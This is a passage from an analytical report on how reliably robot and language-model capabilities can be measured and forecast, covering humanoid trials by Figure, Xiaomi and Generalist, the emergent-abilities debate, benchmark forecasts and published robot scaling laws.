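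Figure did this in the 30-home trial described earlier, in which its robots completed 56% of attempts. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) sets out the rules. Figure fixed the scoring in advance and used the same model for a given task in every home. It gave no credit for partial success and counted any safety intervention as a failure. In the living-room task, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with up to a minute per toy.

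Scoring whole tasks is strict, since a robot that put away each of 14 toys with 96% success would clear the room only about 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56). Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports 237 successes in 420 attempts overall (56%), a rate that chance could move by about five percentage points either way. The trial was unusually well designed, but Figure ran it, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results had not been independently peer reviewed.

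A robot in a demonstration may also be secretly teleoperated. Rivière and Denain suspected this of a demonstration in which 1X's Neo watered plants. To check, an independent observer could disconnect the robot from the network or inspect a log of every remote command. Some companies publish how much human help their robots get. In Physical Intelligence (2026), the robot maker Ultra reports that its machine packed customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of working time, people controlled the machine for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

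Independent comparisons would help, but they are expensive and people can manipulate them. In RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of robot models on real machines. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered as evaluators often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. If a team drops the comparisons its own model is losing, the model's rating rises.

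Average scores also depend on which tasks the testers choose. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Stanford AI Index finding that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots failed 48% of the time, but on different tasks, so the two figures do not show which robots are better.

### Results since February 2026

Robots have become much faster at sorting packages. On 13 May 2026, Figure livestreamed humanoids placing packages barcode-down on a conveyor for eight hours, up from one hour in an earlier run, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). The company then kept the stream going and held a ten-hour contest, in which its robot sorted 12,732 packages and an intern sorted 12,924, according to Spider's Web's *Robot za miliardy przegrał z praktykantem. To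 jest złoto* (2026). The robot averaged 2.83 seconds a package and the intern averaged 2.79, including breaks, so "four times slower" is out of date for this task.

The test took place in Figure's own building, where the conveyor kept returning the same parcels to the robots, according to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*. It therefore didn't test whether the robots could do the same work in a customer's warehouse. Viewers saw robots drop bags and misjudge grips, and the total doesn't include a count of how many packages had the barcode facing down. Figure said nobody steered the robots remotely and they could reset themselves when they got stuck, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*. The task belongs at "validated in lab" until the robots do it for a customer.

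The case for raising the laundry grade is stronger. Weave, another company that uses Physical Intelligence's models, has robots folding customers' clothes, including long-sleeved shirts and trousers, at a San Francisco laundromat. Nobody chooses the clothes to suit the robots, so the robots have to fold some garments that are new to them, although Weave did not test this ability separately. Weave's remote staff still step in to correct folds, and the company measured the results itself. This fits the definition of a pilot deployment, one stage above the grade Rivière and Denain gave.

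Humanoids have also become more reliable at narrow factory jobs. At a Xiaomi car plant, a robot supplying nuts to the production line improved from 90.2% success in March to 98% in July, compared with about 99% for people. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) calculates that the robot would still fail almost eight times in an eight-hour shift, twice as often as a person. Xiaomi did not disclose how often people had to intervene, but it reported that success in unusual situations rose from almost 37% to just over 63%, according to Леви in *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод*. This was the closest Xiaomi came to testing whether the robot's skills transfer to new situations, and the robot still failed more than a third of the time, so it needs somebody nearby.

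City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts at a Chinese wheel-bearing factory with a success rate above 98%. They take 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15 seconds. Training them took about 15,000 practice grasps, and engineers had to keep refining the training data so the robots could cope with oil stains, changing light and people walking past. After a year, the robots had run for about 1,000 hours. If that is the combined total for all dozen or so robots, each had worked for about two 40-hour weeks.

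Generalist, a Californian company, makes the boldest claim about reliability. It reports that GEN-1, a robot foundation model it announced in April 2026, has an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for its previous model and 19% for a model without pretraining. These averages match its results for servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones, each of which required about an hour of robot data. GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, whereas earlier models took about 34.

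Generalist measured all of this itself, and The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributes the figures to the company. The robots also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row and folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without human intervention. If every attempt succeeded, the block-packing run is strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but the shorter T-shirt run only supports a rate below about 3.5%. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach a 99% success rate, and that some jobs would require a higher rate than that.

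GEN-1 had to adapt to a robot's body, because its base model had learned only from people wearing recording devices. But Generalist published no success rates for unfamiliar objects or places. Packing a phone into its case resembles Rivière and Denain's test of inserting small objects, but that test requires objects the robot has not seen before, so GEN-1's result does not change the grade for that task.

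Needing only an hour of data may matter more than the 99%. If a factory can teach a robot a new job in an hour, it can retrain its robots whenever it changes products, so it has less need for skills that transfer. Homes need transfer more, because a family is unlikely to record an hour of demonstrations every time it buys a new pan.

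## Whether sudden gains in machine learning can be predicted

People who expect a "ChatGPT moment" for robots often imagine machines that fail at almost every task one year and manage most of them soon afterwards. Language models are the best place to check whether AI skills arrive this suddenly, because researchers can train the same kind of model at many sizes and give each one thousands of test questions, which nobody can yet do with robots.

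### The dispute over emergent abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, falls smoothly as developers add data, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Wei, Tay and colleagues pointed out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that scores on particular tasks often improve less smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters to make a similar jump.

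Researchers could mistake a skill that needs a larger model for one that needs a different design. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that a different design might help. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change in design.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed sudden gains to the way models are scored. If a test accepts only a perfect answer, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores the same as one that gets none. When they gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3 models of several sizes and measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump disappeared. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under the original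 all-or-nothing rule. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that such scoring could hide gradual gains. But they thought it didn't fully explain the jumps, because some occurred on simple classification tasks, where the answers aren't long enough to be partly right.

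### How steady progress per step becomes a jump

Any task with many steps, including a long sum, follows the same arithmetic as the 14 toys in Figure's living-room test. If the steps are independent and one failure ruins the task, then:

success on the whole task = (success per step)^(number of steps)

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete the task 90% of the time. The table shows a hypothetical robot whose failure rate per step halves every year.

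| Year | Failure per step | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 78% |
| 6 | 0.125% | 88% |

A laboratory that tried the whole task 50 times a year would probably see no successes at the start, about one in year 1 and about 18 in year 3. The skill would seem to its staff to have appeared suddenly. A laboratory that measured each step could have forecast that the success rate would reach 90% after about six and a quarter years. If it had counted 50 steps instead of 100, its forecast would have been only about a year too early. Robotics is especially prone to such surprises because researchers seldom run enough real trials to detect a success rate of 1%.

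Small gains in reliability per step also make much longer tasks possible. A machine that succeeds at each step 99% of the time can do about 69 steps before its chance of finishing falls to 50%. At 99.9%, it can do about 690. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that progress can therefore seem to be slowing on tests of short tasks while the length of task a model can complete is growing fast.

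Real machines can sometimes correct their mistakes, as the Dyna robot did when it kept trying to catch the corner of a garment. Suppose a robot fails at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine failures out of ten. Its uncorrected failure rate is 0.1%, so it finishes the 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. A robot that learned to recover could therefore improve abruptly without its movements becoming more accurate. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles made of simple steps, reports that larger language models make fewer errors per step, but that these errors still compound and the models needed to break the work into parts to stay reliable.

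Failures are also rarely independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged for errors on tokens. A robot might succeed at 99.9% of steps in good light and 98.1% in poor light, and do half its runs in each. Its average is still 99%, but it completes about 53% of 100-step runs, because the failures are concentrated in poor light. Most of the remaining improvement depends on fixing that one problem, and the trend in the average is little help in predicting when engineers will fix it.

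*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that language models became less accurate as a task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Making the models larger did not eliminate this effect, but letting them reason before answering reduced it. A model that succeeds at 99% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If its success rate drops to 98% after the first 50 steps, that chance is only 22%. A forecast based only on short tests would therefore be too high.

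### What experiments since 2025 have found

The way models are scored explains many jumps, but not all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They tested whether the models could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, some models learned and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Most scaling studies train only one model at each size, so a change in the odds of success can easily look like a fixed threshold.

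The two groups still appeared when answers were scored on a continuous scale, so all-or-nothing marking had not created them. Zhao and colleagues found the same split when they reset part of a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times and retrained it partly on multiple-choice questions. Some copies never learned to give a valid answer, although a model three times as large learned to do so every time.

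*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when skills appear during training, using ten copies of a model at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Skills such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each copy, although larger models acquired them earlier on average. Each jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied the new patterns into a version saved just before the jump, it gained most of the skill. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model, though only for small models and very simple tasks.

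*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps and leave others. Generalist has reported a jump in robot models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. The report gives a different kind of example, in which models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That gain came from a new way of using the models, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller ones.

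### Predicting scores from smaller models

OpenAI made the best-known successful forecast, which it describes in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It recorded this second forecast before training ended, so it could not adjust the method to fit the result. But it left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method worked only if smaller models solved each problem at least occasionally.

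Researchers commonly predict a model's score on a task in two steps. They first predict its loss on the task from the model's size and the amount of training data, then predict the score from that loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast the scores of two large models by training 16 small ones with about 1% of the compute. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests and off by about 4 points on average across eight tests.

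Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the first step because errors in it carry over into the second. They predicted scores directly from the amount of computation:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

Here C is the computation used in training, and A and α are constants fitted to each test. For multiple-choice tests, the score that guessing would earn was first subtracted. The formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation, with an average error of about 2 points over 12 tests. The error was largest, at 5.6 points, for school mathematics problems.

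*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) seems to conflict with these successes. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On other tasks, scores fell, went up and down, showed no trend or suddenly shot up. Scores on the same common-sense quiz rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

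This is partly because Krajewski and colleagues chose popular tests and kept their training method consistent. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the training data stay the same. A laboratory can therefore often predict the scores of a bigger version of its own model, but an outsider comparing different companies' models has much less information to predict from. Robot makers often change a robot's hands, cameras and training data between versions, so even their own past results may be a poor guide to the next version's performance.

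How well a model does on questions where it has to write out an answer, instead of choosing from a list, is also partly predictable. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a finished model's mathematics results could have been predicted from models trained with less computation. The forecasts became useful once those models had used at least about a hundredth of the finished model's computation.

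### Predicting a skill that no model has yet

Forecasters have the least evidence when every existing model performs at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get some warning. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task, makes the skill appear in weaker models. With fewer examples, the skill appears only in stronger models. Snell and colleagues measured this shift for different numbers of examples, then extrapolated to the handful that a user might put in a prompt to estimate when a model without fine-tuning will start to do better than chance.

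The researchers tested the method on four skills that larger models had already acquired. On a broad exam, it could predict the gain in models trained with up to 4.3 times as much computation as the models it used. The limit was 3.9 times for school mathematics, but only 1.9 and 2.3 times for the other two skills. The researchers also predicted that Meta's Llama 2 models would start to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

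| Forecast | What it predicted | Furthest ahead, in computation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Success on selected programming problems | At least 1,000 times |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Scores on eight multiple-choice tests | About 200 times |
| Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) | Success on mathematics problems | About 100 times |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on 12 tests | 6.7 times |
| Snell and colleagues | When four skills would first appear | 1.9 to 4.3 times |

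The figure of 200 compares the largest of the 16 small models with the larger of the two targets. The distances can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks and the required accuracy differed. But the long-range forecasts were mostly about skills that smaller models already partly had, and Krajewski and colleagues likewise fitted their formula only to models that clearly beat chance.

None of these methods gives a date by itself. If developers used four times as much computation every year, a prediction made 1,000 times ahead in computation would give about five years' notice, one made 4.3 times ahead about one year, and one made 1.9 times ahead less than six months. The notice would be shorter if customers or investors paid for computation to grow faster. As with costs, forecasting the date requires forecasting spending.

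Signs inside a model might also give warning. Howe (2026) claims in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* to predict when a skill will appear in a particular training run of a small model. In one test, a simple warning sign gave false alarms in all ten runs where the skill could not develop, while a stricter rule gave none. This is a single-author study of small models, and it provides little evidence on whether the method would work on a large one.

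### The record on benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard test conditions on 3 September, less than six months after the release.

A straight line through the first two scores would have predicted about 40% for September. An S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, would have predicted about 66%. The second prediction is much closer, but such a curve can be fitted exactly to any two points, and in March there was only one. The score also depended on the test software. On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. A forecast of when AI would pass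 90% would therefore have been right or wrong depending on which software it meant.

Human forecasters have a mixed record. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which regularly surveys AI experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. However, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says the survey asked about developments relevant to a scenario in which AI speeds up its own research. People who chose to answer it probably followed AI closely, so they may not be typical experts.

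In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predictions, expected AI to beat superforecasters on FRI's ForecastBench test by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that FRI's summary of the survey gave a misleading picture of the full report. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since announced that AI has probably matched them. Although this falls short of beating them, it suggests that the 2028 forecast may have been too cautious.

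### Averages and named tasks

An average can be predictable even when its parts are not. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and AI goes from always failing to always succeeding at each task on its own random date within a five-year period. The average score rises by about 20 points a year, and a forecaster could usually predict to within six months when it will pass 50%. But for any one task, the forecaster would have to give a range of four and a half years to have a 90% chance of being right.

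Real tasks often share a bottleneck. If 40 of the 100 tasks need a better sense of touch, one good sensor could make them all possible at about the same time, and the average would jump too. Individual tasks can also differ from the average in milder ways. While developing GPT-4, OpenAI found that the success rate on a single programming problem could fall as models grew, even though the average over many problems improved steadily.

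A buyer usually needs a robot to do one particular job. Physical Intelligence's average of 52% across household challenges does not indicate when a robot will connect three types of cable inside a computer 99% of the time. Engineers could forecast that better by measuring how often the robot fails at finding each port, at turning the plug and at pushing it in. The date would probably depend on the step that improves most slowly, unless the robot learned to notice a bad connection and try again.

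## Experiments on data, model size and robot performance

Robot makers want to predict a large model's performance from that of smaller ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Since late 2025, several companies and universities have published scaling laws for robots. Most of these laws forecast how accurately a model will predict a movement, which is much easier to measure than how often a robot finishes a job.

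### How researchers run a scaling experiment

In one of the largest public experiments, described in *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 50,000 hours of egocentric video of people using their hands, recorded with head-mounted cameras, along with estimates of the hand movements. In pretraining, the first, broad stage of training, copies of a model learned to predict both the video and the hand movements from between 100 and 50,000 hours of this data. The researchers then fine-tuned every copy on the same robot demonstrations, 50 for each of 50 two-armed tabletop tasks in a simulator, so the copies differed mainly in how much human video they had learned from.

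Each copy attempted every task 50 times under each of three conditions, which makes 2,500 attempts per score. The scene first looked as it had in the demonstrations. Then the researchers changed the background and the surface of the table, and finally they also added clutter and varied the lighting and the table's height. They fitted the scores with:

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours of video)

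The constant b is the gain in success rate, in percentage points, from each tenfold increase in video. For a version of the model that based its movements on the current image alone, b was 4.4 in familiar scenes and 15.9 with new backgrounds. With new backgrounds, the success rate rose from 25.2% at 100 hours of video to 58.1% at 10,000.

Ma and colleagues also varied the number of tasks and scenes in the video. Success rose more steeply when variety grew along with the hours, mostly because those models started lower. At 100 hours, the model trained on 62 tasks did worse than the one trained on 2,288, but both sets of models ended with the same 5,000 hours of video.

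### Why prediction error can mislead

Few groups can run 2,500 attempts on a real robot, so most measure prediction error instead. This is the difference between the movement a model predicts and the movement a person made in a recording that was not used to train the model. Researchers usually square the difference and average it over thousands of moments.

A model can get better at predicting recorded movements without completing more tasks. The average error gives every movement equal weight, though success may depend on only a few. Suppose inserting a plug takes 1,000 movements, all predicted with equal error, and 10 of them decide whether it goes in. A model that halves its error on the other 990 will cut the average almost in half but be no better at inserting the plug. Recordings also leave out many situations a robot gets into once it drifts from the demonstrated path. Some tasks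 can also be done correctly in more than one way. If people reach around a cup on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two paths, which runs into the cup.

The evidence is mixed on how well prediction error tracks robot performance. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) does not use prediction error as its main measure because it did not reliably match success. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) found that prediction error closely tracked the performance of real robots.

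How much human video helps a robot may depend on which movements the task needs. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and raised the human video from 1% to 100% of a pool of about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, the error in predicting the wrist's position fell by about a fifth, but the errors for the wrist's rotation and the fingers did not fall consistently. The researchers suspect that fine movements don't carry over because human and robot hands differ too much and hand tracking is too inaccurate.

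The success rate in the simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. Each score came from only 240 attempts, so chance alone could produce differences of that size.

### Scaling laws from human video

EgoScale comes mainly from researchers at Nvidia. They trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of egocentric video and fitted this formula to the prediction error:

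L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

L is the squared error, ln is the natural logarithm and D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but the unit is probably thousands of hours, because L would otherwise be negative above about 3,000 hours, and a squared error can't be negative. On that reading, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested. The fit is almost perfect, but it is based on only five amounts of data. The formula must also fail before 3 million hours, where the predicted error reaches zero.

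The real robot had two arms and dexterous hands, and its tasks included sorting cards, using tongs and moving liquid with a syringe. Its average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The scores include partial credit, such as 0.5 for separating one card from the deck and getting no further, so 0.71 does not mean that 71% of attempts succeeded. If the score kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of data, it would reach a perfect 1.0 at about 170,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues saw no sign of saturation but declined to extrapolate beyond their data.

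Two other papers report similar curves. *Motus2* (2026) reports the same kind of straight-line fit against the logarithm of data, for 2,000 to 20,000 hours of human video. In *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), the Chinese retailer JD claims that its robot's score was still rising at the largest amount of human video it used. Each group used its own data, model and robot, so these results support the general shape of the curve but do not replicate EgoScale's robot scores.

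### GEN-0 and its claimed phase transition

Generalist, the company behind GEN-1, used several times as much data as any of these groups. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation recorded in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company fitted a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

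Here L is the prediction error on a task after fine-tuning, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the task. The text of the announcement doesn't give a value for α, which a forecaster would need most. Halving the error would take four times as much data if α were 0.5, and about 1,000 times as much if α were 0.1.

Generalist AI also claims to have found a "phase transition" in model size. Its models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, which it calls ossification, while those with 6 billion and 7 billion kept learning. If there is a sharp change, it lies between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, but the announcement describes no models of intermediate size, so a jump can't be distinguished from gradual improvement. The company measured prediction error on a single withheld task. The small models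 might also have stalled because their training settings did not suit them.

Xu and colleagues' work offers a distant parallel. They trained a small network and a larger one to roll a ball to a target, and only the larger network's success rate improved predictably with more demonstrations. This supports the idea that a model can be too small to benefit from more data, but it does not show whether the same is true of models with billions of parameters.

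Generalist reports that more pretraining raised real robots' success rates in blind comparisons. The best results, up to 99%, also used more than 550 hours of data from the tasks themselves. Nobody outside the company has replicated these findings.

### RoboJEPA and the scaling of world models

A world model predicts what will happen if a robot makes a given movement. The robot can then compare many possible sequences of movements and choose the one whose predicted outcome looks most like a picture of the goal. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained such models at Meta, with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The error followed:

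L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, E is the error that would remain no matter how much computation was used, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. When γ is zero, the formula is an ordinary power law. A positive γ makes the error approach E faster as computation grows.

The researchers fitted the formula to models of up to 2 billion parameters and tested it on models with 4 billion and 8 billion. On real-robot recordings, its predictions were off by an average of 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for the ordinary power law. Most robot scaling laws have been tested less rigorously. But the researchers chose the formula from four candidates because it did best on the two larger models, so a fair test of that choice would require an even larger model.

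The fit also suggested that the models were already close to E. The researchers then lowered E by changing the last stage of training. They made each model predict ten steps ahead instead of two, working from its own predictions, and gave it some sharper images.

The same change made performance rise steadily with computation in a planning task where a simulated arm had to reach round an obstacle. Before the change, a model with 300 million parameters beat one with 1 billion, although larger models generally predicted better. In another task, no model pushed an object towards its target until training had used about 10²² operations, although the pass-or-fail scoring may explain part of the sudden improvement. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at moving one to a new place.

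| Study | Training data | Tested on | What the formula predicts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist AI | Up to 270,000 hours of manipulation | 16 sets of tasks, some on real robots | Prediction error | Company claim, not replicated |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | Real two-armed robot | Prediction error | Led by Nvidia, robot scores not replicated |
| Zholus and colleagues | 15,022 hours of robot video | Simulated and real arms | Prediction error | Led by Meta, not replicated, models public |
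| Ma and colleagues | 100 to 50,000 hours of human video | Mainly simulated two-armed robot | Task success | Mostly universities, data and models public |
| Xu and colleagues | Robot demonstrations | Simulated arm | Task success | Mostly a university, not replicated |

### The curse of precision

Xu and colleagues asked how many demonstrations a robot needs as a task becomes less forgiving. Their simulated arm inserted a peg into a hole, stacked slender blocks and rolled a ball to a target. For each task, they varied the tolerance, such as the gap between peg and hole, and trained more than 100 models in all. At a fixed tolerance, failures followed a power law:

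log(1 − S) = a × log(N) + b

S is the success rate, 1 − S is the failure rate, N is the number of demonstrations, and a and b are fitted constants. Since a is negative, the failure rate falls as demonstrations increase. If a is −0.5, the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so cutting it from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as many demonstrations (10^(1/0.5) = 100). Cutting it to 0.1% takes another 100-fold increase.

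The fitted exponents ranged from −0.72 for the loosest peg to −0.06 for the most delicate stack of blocks. Tighter tolerances made each extra demonstration worth less. The second formula describes how the data needed for a chosen success rate depends on the tolerance:

log(N) = m / (P − c) + n

P is the tolerance in millimetres, m and n are constants fitted for that success rate, and c is the tightest tolerance the system could reach. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, so N rises faster than exponentially. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres.

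The table applies the two formulas to the peg task, assuming base-2 logarithms in the second. With that base, the paper's two sets of fitted constants roughly agree.

| Gap between peg and hole | Exponent a | Increase in data to cut failures tenfold | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | −0.72 | 24 times | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | −0.58 | 53 times | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | −0.49 | 110 times | 39,000 |
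| 5 mm | −0.35 | 720 times | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | −0.19 | 180,000 times | 28.5 million |

Most of the last column is extrapolation, since the paper's examples of dataset sizes run from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. The second formula also has weaker support than its close fit suggests. Xu and colleagues obtained some of the values of N that they fitted by extending the lines from the first formula beyond their data. Each point came from one training run, and all the experiments were in simulation, with models that learned only by imitation. A robot that also learned by trial and error might follow a different law.

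The limit c depends on the whole system. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres. At that limit, the robot could not learn to fit a peg with a 3-millimetre gap, however many demonstrations it was given. Varying the objects and their positions less between attempts lowered the limit to 1.00 millimetre.

Changing the demonstrations helped too. The original demonstrator, a computer program, made small corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with a 5-millimetre gap. A bolder program that pushed the peg straight in succeeded about half the time. Yet models trained on its successful attempts had a limit of 1.27 millimetres, probably because its movements were less ambiguous.

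Industrial assembly can require tolerances below a millimetre. If the formula is right, none of the four versions of this system could meet them with more data alone. Engineers have traditionally achieved such precision by modelling the robot and its surroundings mathematically, without demonstrations.

### Why the Open-HumanWAM lines give no date

In familiar scenes, the first version of Ma and colleagues' model succeeded 71.2% of the time after 100 hours of human video and 80.0% after 10,000. To satisfy a buyer who wants 99%, it would have to gain another 19 points. At 4.43 points per tenfold increase in video, that would take 4.3 more tenfold increases, to about 200 million hours. Generalist says it collects more than 10,000 hours a week. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting 200 million would take nearly 400 years, or about eight if the rate doubled every year.

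The figure of 200 million hours depends on the choice of formula. A power law, which failures followed for Xu and colleagues, also fits the scores at 100 and 10,000 hours exactly, with an exponent of only about −0.08. Under that formula, the model would need about 3 × 10²⁰ hours to reach 99%, more than a trillion times as many.

The straight lines also cannot both continue past about 800,000 hours. Success with new backgrounds was lower than success in familiar scenes but rising faster, and would overtake it at about that point if both trends continued from 10,000 hours. The robot would then do better in surroundings it had never seen than in those where it had learned the tasks.

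A second version of the model predicted a video of what should happen next and then chose movements to match. In familiar scenes, it succeeded 87.9% of the time with no human video and between 87.4% and 89.0% with 100 to 50,000 hours of it. The remaining failures may have causes that human video does not address, such as too few robot demonstrations or a poor view of the gripper, so this flat trend does not show that the robot will never reach 99%. When the researchers added wrist cameras and fine-tuned for longer, success rose to 92.1%.

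In a separate comparison with 1,000 hours of video, a new design that used predicted video and a different way of describing movements raised success in familiar scenes from 76.3% to 88.5%. On the first version's trend line, the same gain would have required about 570 times as much data, so a forecaster who extended that line would not have predicted the gain from the new design.

Extrapolating over a shorter range was more accurate. For the second version with new backgrounds, a line through the scores at 100 and 5,000 hours predicts 70.2% at 50,000 hours, and the actual score was 73.2%. With everything randomized, the prediction is 38.5%, and the actual score was 42.9%. A company deciding whether to buy ten times as much video could use forecasts this accurate, provided it kept the same model and tasks.

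### What scale leaves for engineers

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work still needed to make a model that has learned from many robots work on a particular one. Engineers have to align the cameras, match the model's outputs to the robot's controller, adjust how hard the robot presses on things, and make sure it can stop safely and recover from mistakes. Two robots given the same command to move a hand slightly forward can press on an object with different force.

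Three of the survey's authors sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by where the main work remained. They placed none under safe stopping and recovery. Since nobody has solved those problems, they interpret this as a sign of neglect. The sorting was rough, as all three initially agreed on only 10 of the 21. The authors also checked how nine groups of systems had reported their results, and could not find counts of safety stops, interventions or recoveries for seven of them. Two robots with the same success rate may therefore need very different amounts of human work.

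The survey leaves open how much of this work more data could remove. It cites the roboticist Ken Goldberg, who argues that robotics has nothing like the internet's supply of text, because few recordings pair what a robot saw with the commands it received. He thinks useful data will accumulate only after engineers combine learning with older methods well enough for robots to work reliably.

Those who expect scale to be enough reply that the data shortage is ending. Generalist titled a section of its announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", and Zheng and colleagues call the transfer of skills from people to robots "fundamentally a scaling phenomenon". On this view, people working with their hands can supply the data that the internet lacks, because a head camera and hand tracking record what a person saw and did. Ma and colleagues found that 1,000 hours of human video prepared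 a model better than 5,000 hours of robot recordings, although the human video probably covered a wider range of scenes.

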